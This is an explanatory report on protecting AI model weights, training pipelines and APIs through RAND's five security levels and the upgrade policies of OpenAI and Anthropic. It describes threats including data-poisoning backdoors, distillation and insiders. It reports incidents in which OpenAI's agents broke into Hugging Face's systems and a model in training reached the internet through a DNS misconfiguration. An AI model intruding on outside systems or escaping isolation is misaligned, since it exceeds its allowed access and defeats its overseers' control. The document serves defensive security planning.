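# Staged security upgrades for AI model weights, training pipelines and inference services

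## What is being protected, from whom, and what the security levels mean

Security for advanced AI models means keeping outsiders and disloyal insiders from stealing the models, tampering with them, or copying their abilities through the services that sell access to them. The companies with the most to protect, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models private and sell access to them. They cannot install every protection at once, because some controls take weeks while a data centre fit to keep out a foreign intelligence service takes years and needs different chips, different buildings and vetted people. So companies upgrade in stages, and must decide which upgrade comes first, what should trigger the next one, and who is responsible for it. People debating these decisions mostly use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by RAND, an American non-profit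 research organisation.

### Three assets and how their loss differs

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. RAND focused on weights because they hold the result of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive to develop. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid these costs and pay only to run the model, for which the report cites an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

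The loss is also permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, explains that when developers publish a model's weights, hosting sites can later take the model down, but nobody can recall the copies people have already saved. The same holds for stolen weights, and a thief has none of a developer's legal or commercial reasons for caution. The model's trained refusals offer little protection either. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish, who previously worked on Anthropic's security team, said that his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, an openly released Meta model, for a few hundred dollars. While a model stays private, its developer can monitor customers and ban those who misuse it, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machines. CBS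 News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused its Claude models.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that a theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. That looks like an upper bound, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one available for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading private models less than one year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks.

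The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and stored checkpoints (saved intermediate copies) that produce a model. An attacker may want to alter it rather than steal from it. Poisoned data or altered code can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and later models that reuse the data or start from the same checkpoint may inherit it. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) described another kind of sabotage, gradual and hard to detect, that leaves a developer spending time and computing power on models that underperform. A developer can recover from this, but only after noticing it and finding a clean version to restore.

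The inference API is the online service through which customers send requests to a model and get answers without receiving its weights. A rival that collects enough answers can train its own model to imitate the original, which security specialists call adversarial distillation when the rival has no permission. US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to extraction from American models. Because this extraction is gradual, the developer can still slow or close accounts while it is under way.

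### The attackers, and how RAND graded them

RAND's report covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, including mimicry by distillation. It does not cover poisoned training data or most API abuse other than distillation. Later work has started to address what the report leaves out. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes matching levels of protection against backdoors, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* does the same for research secrets, some of which can be leaked in one brief conversation. A developer's claim to meet one of the 2024 levels therefore applies only to its weights, and its training data may have far weaker protection.

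RAND identified 38 attack vectors within its scope, meaning ways someone might reach the weights and get them out. Many are mundane, such as unpatched software, cracked passwords or a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others are espionage methods, such as reading data from the signals that equipment gives off, bribing an engineer or placing an agent among the job candidates. The list extends to armed break-in and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. One of the public cases is the breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager. The breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix for the flaw came out.

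Strong defences against one route of attack do not make up for weak defences against another, so a company with perfect network defences can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The grade applies to the operation rather than the organisation behind it, so a skilled criminal gang counts as OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks and as OC3 when it puts its full effort into attacking one company. Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it, and the paper describes the boundaries as points on a continuum.

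RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31) to decide which attackers could use which routes. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the rest included government specialists, security professionals from industry and experts on insider threats. They scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed by each route against an average technology company with only the protections that everyone has. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker materially closer to the weights, even if it could not obtain them alone. RAND circulated draft scores, collected objections and held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the final scores roughly represent the centre of expert opinion, not an average. RAND generally placed each defence in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above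 1. Eight of the 38 routes were judged likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5.

These are informed judgements, which the authors did not test by attacking a sample of AI companies. They say that their lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every measure listed for a level and still be breached by an attacker whom that level should stop.

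The experts also agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. On defence against states, some thought the third level's measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The 2024 report warns that its scores may understate the threat, with good reason, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores may also become outdated. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by Nevo, the report's lead author, expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources of their own. If that is right, some attacks that required an intelligence agency in 2024 will become possible for criminals.

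### The five security levels

The levels, SL1 to SL5, describe defences by the attackers they should defeat, so that SL3 answers OC3 and so on.

- SL1 should stop amateurs, such as a hobbyist who tries the same attack on thousands of targets, but not a professional hacker who makes a moderate effort.
- SL2 should stop most professional opportunists, such as a skilled individual in search of easy victims, but not a disgruntled employee, because its threat model leaves insiders out.
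- SL3 should stop insiders and cybercrime groups, such as Lapsus$, which tricked its way into the chip maker Nvidia and took source code, but not a state-sponsored group at its routine work.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, the kind that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year, but not the handful to which such a power gives priority.
- SL5 should stop most of those priority operations, but it promises much less against a government that turns its own services on a company at home, because RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret.

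SL1 to SL4 are each defined as a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, while SL5 is defined more weakly as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, because products on the market and ordinary industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Each level from SL2 upwards includes every measure from the levels below it, so the levels imply stages. The effort also rises steeply, with RAND calling for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Much of SL1 comes with modern cloud services and standard products. SL2 mainly requires applying the fundamentals everywhere. SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4 the organisation stops relying on software at critical points and moves those protections into hardware,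 which may mean setting up data centres differently. At SL5 it keeps the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Engineers may not plug an outside device into that network even to debug a critical fault in a running service, so the company has to accept longer outages. The experts disagreed most about the measures that do the most harm to productivity and working culture.

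RAND generally advises organisations to get the controls of one level working well before spending on the next. But it says an organisation that must climb several levels within a few years should start early on the slow measures from the higher levels. This exception may matter more than the general advice, because some of the work is slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but work on hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Ladish, drawing on RAND's interim findings, said SL5 could take up to five years of research and development. He guessed that it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, though he didn't claim that figure was precise. Several groups want to shorten the wait. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, which aimed in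 May 2025 to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) builds on RAND's top level.

### Where developers stand

Some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, the class of attacker that SL3 addresses, while others have made no public security commitment, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A public commitment does not show outsiders whether the defences work.

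The more specific estimates of developers' security levels come from people with inside knowledge of the field. In February 2024 Ladish offered an "informed guess" that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She added that no one states this publicly. Neither speaker presented a test or an audit, and the newer estimate is more than a year old. SL3 is a reasonable working assumption for the better-defended companies, but it would be optimistic for the industry as a whole.

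*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an example of defences in this range. It describes an unnamed developer that limits how much data employees' devices can send out, requires several people to approve access to especially sensitive assets, allows only approved software on staff machines, and monitors centrally for unusual activity. These controls are meant to stop non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Several of the controls match what RAND asks for at SL3 or above, but a developer that does not defend against sophisticated insiders arguably falls short of SL3, since insiders are one of the two main threats that level addresses. The developer also gives its own AI model occasional access to fairly sensitive internal resources. Thiergart argues that developers must treat such models as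 a new type of insider threat, which RAND's grades of human attackers do not describe.

Economic incentives are a reason to expect companies to settle around SL3. Ladish argues that a company's interest in protecting its intellectual property may be enough to get it to SL3, and in some cases to SL4, but not to SL5, because a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. He expects that governments will have to share the work.

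### What is known of actual theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. The two accounts are consistent if "theft" means a break-in and "leak" covers weights that escape in other ways. Companies in the field have also lost other valuable assets. Intruders got into Microsoft's email systems, and, according to Thiergart, a Google engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design.

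The absence of confirmed model thefts is some evidence that criminal groups have not stolen one, but little evidence that states have not. A criminal group that stole a famous model would have reason to sell it, post it or boast of it, so the theft would probably become public. A state would keep quiet, and the developer might never notice because copying leaves the original in place.

Allegations have filled part of that gap. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had already infiltrated the two companies, as NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports. Because he worked at both, his opinion that they vet staff too loosely carries some weight. But the article gives no proof of a spy, and a spy employed at either company would still have to get the weights out.

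Better evidence may come from Congress. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illicit access to the companies' weights, and how the companies defend against such theft. Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are known, which is less precise than the December 2025 finding that none had been publicly confirmed. Full answers from the companies would add evidence about both past thefts and their security levels, which are now guesses. None of the five immediately responded to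 Reuters' request for comment.

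## How organisations decide the order and timing of upgrades

A developer at roughly SL3 that wants to reach a higher level has many controls to install and must decide which to start now. The decision depends mainly on how much risk each control removes for its cost, which other controls it depends on, and how long it takes to build. These considerations often conflict.

### Cost, dependencies and lead time

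The obvious approach is to rank controls by risk removed per unit of cost and work down the list. This favours cheap, routine measures such as installing software updates promptly, and is usually right for a company with weak basic security. The ranking also has to account for lost work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring its models' behaviour at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. The burden on staff is harder to measure. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about the models that companies run internally, recommends surveying employees before choosing controls and warns that proposals which ignore implementation costs will lead to more inertia.

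A control's value also changes as the company installs others. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of dated goals, describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". A cap on network traffic removes little risk while an engineer can still carry the weights out on a drive, but it removes much more once the company blocks that route. A ranking of controls may therefore be wrong within months.

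A control that removes little risk by itself can still come early in the order if other controls depend on it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows only tested and signed code to run in a weight enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights, so a company needs a working system for testing and signing code before it can open one. The draft also lets only people with the highest grade of vetting enter the protected rooms without an escort, so a finished building is of little use until the company has staff with that vetting. An inventory of models and copies comes before nearly everything else, because a company can't protect copies it doesn't know about.

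Long lead times are the biggest problem with a simple ranking. Controls that need new chips or buildings are expensive and remove no risk for years, so they tend to rank low, and a company that works strictly from the top will start its slowest projects last. Some of these projects may be impossible to start late. The SL5 draft warns that companies must approach chip makers while the makers are still designing a chip's architecture, because companies can't influence a product plan after it is set.

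### Working back from the date

A company that knows when it will need a control can work out when to begin:

latest start = date needed − lead time − testing time

Suppose a developer expects one of its models to cross a capability threshold in 18 months and wants three controls working by then. The controls and figures here are invented.

| Control | Lead time | Testing time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
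| Two-person approval for copying weights | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months from now |
| Chips that encrypt data while using it | 18 months | 6 months | 6 months ago |
| A building shielded against eavesdropping | 30 months | 6 months | 18 months ago |

The approval rule can wait nine months without being late, but it probably shouldn't, because it is cheap and would reduce risk straight away. The model arrives in month 18, so even if the developer orders the chips and the building today, the chips will be six months late (month 24) and the building eighteen months late (month 36). The developer can hold the model back, use weaker controls that it can install quickly until the upgrades are ready, or accept the risk. It will also feel pressure to cut the testing time, which is the easiest number in the formula to reduce and the hardest for an outsider to check.

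In practice nobody knows the date. A developer can still decide by comparing the cost of preparing early with the expected loss from waiting. It should start early if

cost of starting early < probability of being caught unready × resulting loss

In the chip example, the developer might have to choose between ordering today, which would give it working chips in month 24, and waiting six months for a clearer forecast, which would give it chips in month 30. If it sees a 15% chance that the threshold falls between those dates, and expects to lose $400 million if it is unready, waiting carries an expected loss of $60 million. Ordering early is then worth an extra cost of $25 million. With a 5% chance, the expected loss would be $20 million, and the developer should wait. Only the extra cost of ordering early matters, such as the risk of buying the wrong chip, because the developer will pay the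 rest of the price either way. This calculation slightly understates the case for ordering early, because if the threshold arrives before month 24, ordering early still shortens the time the developer is unready by six months.

The loss is the weakest input to the inequality. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses will start the upgrade later than the public would want. The probability is also a guess, so the inequality is most useful when its two sides differ by a factor of ten and errors in either guess don't change the answer.

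### Capability thresholds as a trigger

Developers have mostly tied upgrades to what their models can do, so that a test result triggers the upgrade rather than a forecast date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is an early example. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, which concerned help with making weapons of mass destruction, though it had not confirmed this. Under the inequality above, upgrading before confirmation makes sense if the protections are nearly ready and the possible loss is large. Anthropic says ASL-3 security aims to provide a high degree of protection against most attackers who try to steal weights, but that it cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness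 against future attackers.

Google DeepMind links its thresholds directly to RAND's levels. The 2025 editions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend security of about SL2 for a model that gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers. Outsiders can interpret RAND's levels more easily than a company's private scale, but the levels have the limits described earlier, and recommending a level does not show that the company has reached it.

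OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must protect a High model with security controls that meet a defined standard. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified sufficient controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those controls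 were.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. The company introduced stricter requirements for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

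Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold. It was moving them one at a time into environments that met the new standard, starting with research on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

The threshold did stop some work, and OpenAI reports that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But the company wrote the standard in the same weeks that it applied it, sixteen months after publishing a rule that depended on such a standard. It also continued the work on Astra that met the new requirements. This satisfies the 2025 rule only if the August requirements amount to a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did.

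A threshold that is reached only when the danger arrives leaves time only for controls that take days or weeks to introduce. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in August it could not rule out Critical. If it had ordered special chips with an 18-month lead time on the day of the February release, they would still have been a year from delivery in August. The controls OpenAI listed that month appear to be ones that can be introduced in days or weeks.

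One remedy is to set a lower threshold mainly to start the slow work, as OpenAI does for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the upper one, Critical, when it can improve AI by itself. One sign of this is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI explains that the large investments needed at Critical must be well under way by the time a model reaches High. This applies the scheduling rule to a capability instead of a date. It works only if the time between the two levels is longer than the slowest control takes to build, and in cybersecurity that time was about half a year.

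### Calendar goals and Anthropic's Roadmap

A company can also set dates without waiting for a test result. Anthropic moved in this direction with the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable", and to report publicly on whether it meets them. Many goals need several departments to cooperate, sometimes against commercial priorities, and Anthropic wants the public dates to act as a "forcing function" that gives them a reason to do so.

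The Roadmap covers safeguards, alignment and policy as well as security. The goals most relevant to theft and tampering had the following status in October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three long-range security projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two by 2 April |
| List what work on isolated networks would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
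| Prototype a check that outputs come from a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Keep central records of critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the Roadmap's earlier wording, describes a goal of testing on a small scale how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. On 5 May, ten days before the first part of the project was due, Anthropic moved the date back by four and a half months. It wanted the same people to speed up the broad list of improvements, which it expected to benefit safety more. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it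 thinks powerful AI may arrive.

By October Anthropic had built test environments to measure the lost productivity, had started putting the identified controls into live use, and planned to run some of its inference systems in isolated environments soon. This was a considerable change from the doubts of May, and suggests that the study was worth finishing. However, Anthropic had not focused on the physical security part of the trial, though it still considered the goal broadly achieved in substance. Physical protection is among the slowest things to build, so it was a bad part to leave for later. In the same October revision, Anthropic added data-centre physical security to its 2027 goal because it is building more data centres of its own.

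The original February list of candidate projects also included a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles and a study of confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated while in use) across all of Anthropic's research. The company chose neither as one of its first two projects. It may have had good reasons, and the policy asked for no more than three, but both projects are slow work, which benefits most from an early start.

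Calendar goals let a company begin slow work before any warning sign appears, but AI does not progress on a fixed schedule. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its largest security goal, the broad hardening against theft of weights and tampering with training, is not due until 1 July 2027, and Anthropic does not list it among the goals it expects to meet in time. If the early forecast is right, the main upgrade will arrive several months late. A "strong majority" of improvements is also an odd target for a company that describes security as a matter of the weakest link, since an attacker will look for the weaknesses that remain.

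### How incidents reorder a plan

OpenAI changed its order of work within days after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. It paused any use of its most advanced models in research clusters where a run could execute code or reach the internet through its tools. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

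After the incident, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. It began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time. It then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Astra had no part in the break-in, but the two events came so close together that OpenAI responded to both with its August measures, and it is hard to say which of those measures it would have taken because of a threshold alone.

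An incident can prove that a particular route works, which a forecast cannot do. It also makes managers willing to approve measures they would have rejected a month earlier. But a company in a hurry may skimp on testing. On 18 August OpenAI described new network controls, designed so that one compromised workload could not by itself open a path to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, citing OpenAI's own account, reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this was its second pause in three months, and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The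 misconfiguration does not prove that OpenAI rushed, but it shows why the scheduling rule counts testing time separately, since one of the controls OpenAI had described as in place had a flaw.

Incidents can also delay long projects. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In the most serious, in April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model on limited release. On 5 May, Anthropic moved its people from the isolated-network study to general hardening. It did not cite the breach as its reason, so any link is a guess. The decision may well have been correct, since a company with gaps in its contractor access should probably fix them before planning a network with no outside connections. But a developer that always fixes the latest failure first will keep postponing projects that take three years.

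### Being able to reach SL5 in six months

The SL5 Task Force wants leading AI companies to have the option of SL5, the highest level of security, by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to do so. This would let companies begin the slow work without deciding in advance exactly when they will need SL5. The six months start after a company has completed the parts that take years, such as constructing suitable facilities, buying hardware with the right features and developing an organisation that can vet and supervise its people. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore concentrates on requirements with long lead times and leaves many familiar controls for later editions.

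The shielded building in the invented example had a lead time of 30 months and needed six months of testing. If the developer completes 24 months of construction in advance, six months of building and six of testing remain. It can then wait until 12 months before the threshold, when forecasts should be better, to decide whether to finish. The early spending buys that option, which the developer may never use. To meet the Task Force's aim in full, the developer would have to complete more of the work in advance, because the six months in that aim must also include testing.

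The Task Force intends the SL5 option mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. It reasons that such a company's best models would be more valuable for internal research than for serving customers, and that states would have strong reasons to steal them or to keep rivals from having them. But Anthropic's earliest date for something similar is early 2027, at least a year before the option would exist. Unless that forecast is too early, the first company to get there will do so without SL5.

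Nobody has yet activated SL5 from a prepared state, so the six-month target is untested. Some of the preparations may be hard to keep on standby, because vetted staff leave and chips go out of date, although a building can sit half-used. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and a company that needed new legal authority might not get it within six months.

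### Protecting the riskiest models first

A company can also shorten the task by applying the strongest security to fewer models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this "differential security". It proposes that companies give extra protection to internal models that pose more risk than their best public model. Under the proposal, this protection would be at least strong enough to stop OC4 attacks, which are the regular operations of leading state agencies.

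The company would first list every model it runs internally, including modified versions of its public models. An automated process would then sort them by what they can do, what internal systems they can reach, and what might happen if someone stole or corrupted them or if they acted against the company. The risky models would get full testing and stronger controls, and the company would publish dated milestones for moving towards SL4. Some research models are easy to miss, such as versions without safety training, versions with dangerous skills deliberately strengthened, and versions trained to misbehave so that others can study the behaviour. A company may never test these models against its thresholds because it never plans to release them.

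The essay credits OpenAI with accepting part of the principle, because its framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it. OpenAI put this into practice in August 2026, when it applied its strictest requirements to work with Astra and all other cyber-related workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges safeguards by stage, with isolation during research, then testing and close monitoring during internal use, then protection against misuse once customers have the model. Either arrangement could miss a small research model that nobody has assessed.

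Starting with internal models also lets a company try strict controls on a few people before imposing them on everyone. This is an advantage because the biggest unknown in many of these plans is how much the controls will reduce productivity.

The proposal makes most sense for models that are more capable than anything the company has released, and for those with access to the systems that train other models. It makes less sense for a version of the company's public model that has had its safety training removed. If the public model's own weights stay at SL3, a thief can take those and cheaply remove the safety training himself, as Ladish's group did with Llama 2, so guarding the modified version more closely adds almost no protection.

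### Whether goals that can change are binding

Anthropic can revise its Roadmap at any time, and critics doubt that such goals restrain it. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments. He objects that nothing in it would stop Anthropic from releasing a finished model. Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but it decides for itself whether its own argument is strong enough, so the policy depends on trust. He adds that the old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they constrained Anthropic. If a promised control later proved expensive, the company had to install it anyway or admit that it hadn't.

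Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to build protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the industry moves, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security of about SL4 for models that could automate research is one of its industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic does not commit to reaching it alone. It admits that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

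The argument has some force for security in particular. If three companies hold models of similar ability and only one reaches SL4, a state can still steal from either of the others, so the upgrade is expensive for that company and makes the world only slightly safer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI makes a similar argument that a developer which holds back alone can fall behind. According to the summary, OpenAI wants common thresholds at which every developer must show that its safeguards work.

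But this argument about competition only gives Anthropic a reason not to promise SL4 alone. It doesn't justify avoiding firm dates in the Roadmap, because Anthropic says it expects to achieve those goals regardless of what other companies do. Nor does it show that one company couldn't reach SL4 by itself. The better evidence that a company can't reach the highest level alone is the SL5 draft's doubts about private vetting, but those concern SL5, not SL4.

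Anthropic's policy still includes some firmer promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads the field with a model capable of automating research, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. The policy doesn't promise a delay if a strong competitor with worse protections is close behind. Zvi points out this gap and thinks this situation is the most likely one. That seems right, given how close together the leading companies have been.

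Anthropic cites the ASL-3 protections as proof that its policy works as a forcing function. This is its best example, but it also supports the company's critics, because Anthropic built those protections under the earlier policy, which committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. That deadline was effective because missing it would have delayed a product, whereas missing a Roadmap date has no similar consequence.

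Anthropic's record over the Roadmap's first eight months is still fairly good. It moved the date of one security goal, published its reason, and finished most of the work it had described by the new date. It completed another goal, on finding weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse, almost three months early. OpenAI's stricter rule stopped more work, but OpenAI wrote the standard that ended the stoppage and then began revising the rule. A firm threshold is still stronger than a target date, even if the company can rewrite it, because it can hold up the company's work for a few weeks, but the difference is smaller than the wording of the two policies suggests.

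Anthropic's broad security goal, due on 1 July 2027, is much larger and harder than anything it has completed so far. Outsiders will struggle to judge the result. Anthropic withholds parts of the public Roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and only its full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company see the whole text. Its policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the security works.

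## Limiting who can reach the weights and what can leave

A developer can add many protections for its weights within weeks or months, using the chips and buildings it already has. It first finds every copy of the weights and moves the copies onto a few controlled systems. It then reduces the number of people and programs that can reach those systems, and finally limits how much data can leave them. The data limit comes last because a limit at one data centre would not protect a forgotten copy in another.

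RAND considered most of these controls urgent in 2024. It told developers to gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, authorise fewer people to reach them, harden the interfaces through which people use the model, and run insider threat programmes. Anthropic included egress limits, control of the software on staff devices and two-party authorisation in its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes ten such controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's second report, the August list has the same ten, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and did not identify which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which controls have gaps.

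These controls are faster to put in place than a new building, but they can still delay a developer's main work. Anthropic paused a new model's pre-training (the first and usually most expensive stage of training) for more than a month while it strengthened protections against theft of its weights and other intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

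### Finding the copies and moving them

A large developer has many copies of each model. Training jobs save checkpoints, engineers make compressed versions that are cheaper to run, and each group of machines that serves customers loads its own copy. Backups and test systems hold more. An inventory records where each copy is, who is responsible for it and whether anyone still needs it. Although an inventory doesn't stop attacks by itself, the developer can use it to find copies on poorly defended machines, which are the ones a thief would choose, and delete or move them.

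Weight files are so large that a search of the company's storage should find most of them. Keeping an accurate inventory is harder because training jobs keep producing new checkpoints. The storage system can register each checkpoint as a job writes it, so researchers only have to label it and set a deletion date. The inventory can miss copies made outside that system, especially copies of small or compressed models, which look like any other big file.

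Once the developer knows where the copies are, it can move them onto a few systems and prevent new copies from being made elsewhere. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy tools to block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. This stops engineers from carelessly leaving a checkpoint in an ordinary storage account, and thieves from copying the weights to a less closely monitored part of the company's cloud before taking them out. Researchers lose some flexibility because they can no longer send a checkpoint to whichever cluster has spare machines.

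Centralising the weights also means that an intruder who breaks into the central system may find everything there. A company still needs a spare copy, because a fire or a bad software update could otherwise destroy the model. The *Issue Brief* on basic security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends both strong encryption of stored weights and robust backups. An encrypted backup is a reasonable compromise if the developer stores the key elsewhere.

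Selling access to models limits how far a company can reduce the number of places that hold their weights. In February, Anthropic offered its main models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it supplied a version for national security work on Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret data. That probably puts weights in data centres belonging to several companies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects the problem to grow because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

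### Reducing the number of people and programs with access

Every person who can reach the weights is someone an attacker can trick, bribe or threaten. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least one is then about 63% with 1,000 accounts and about 5% with 50. The real benefit of cutting access is smaller because a capable attacker will concentrate on the remaining 50, but the security team can watch 50 people more closely than 1,000.

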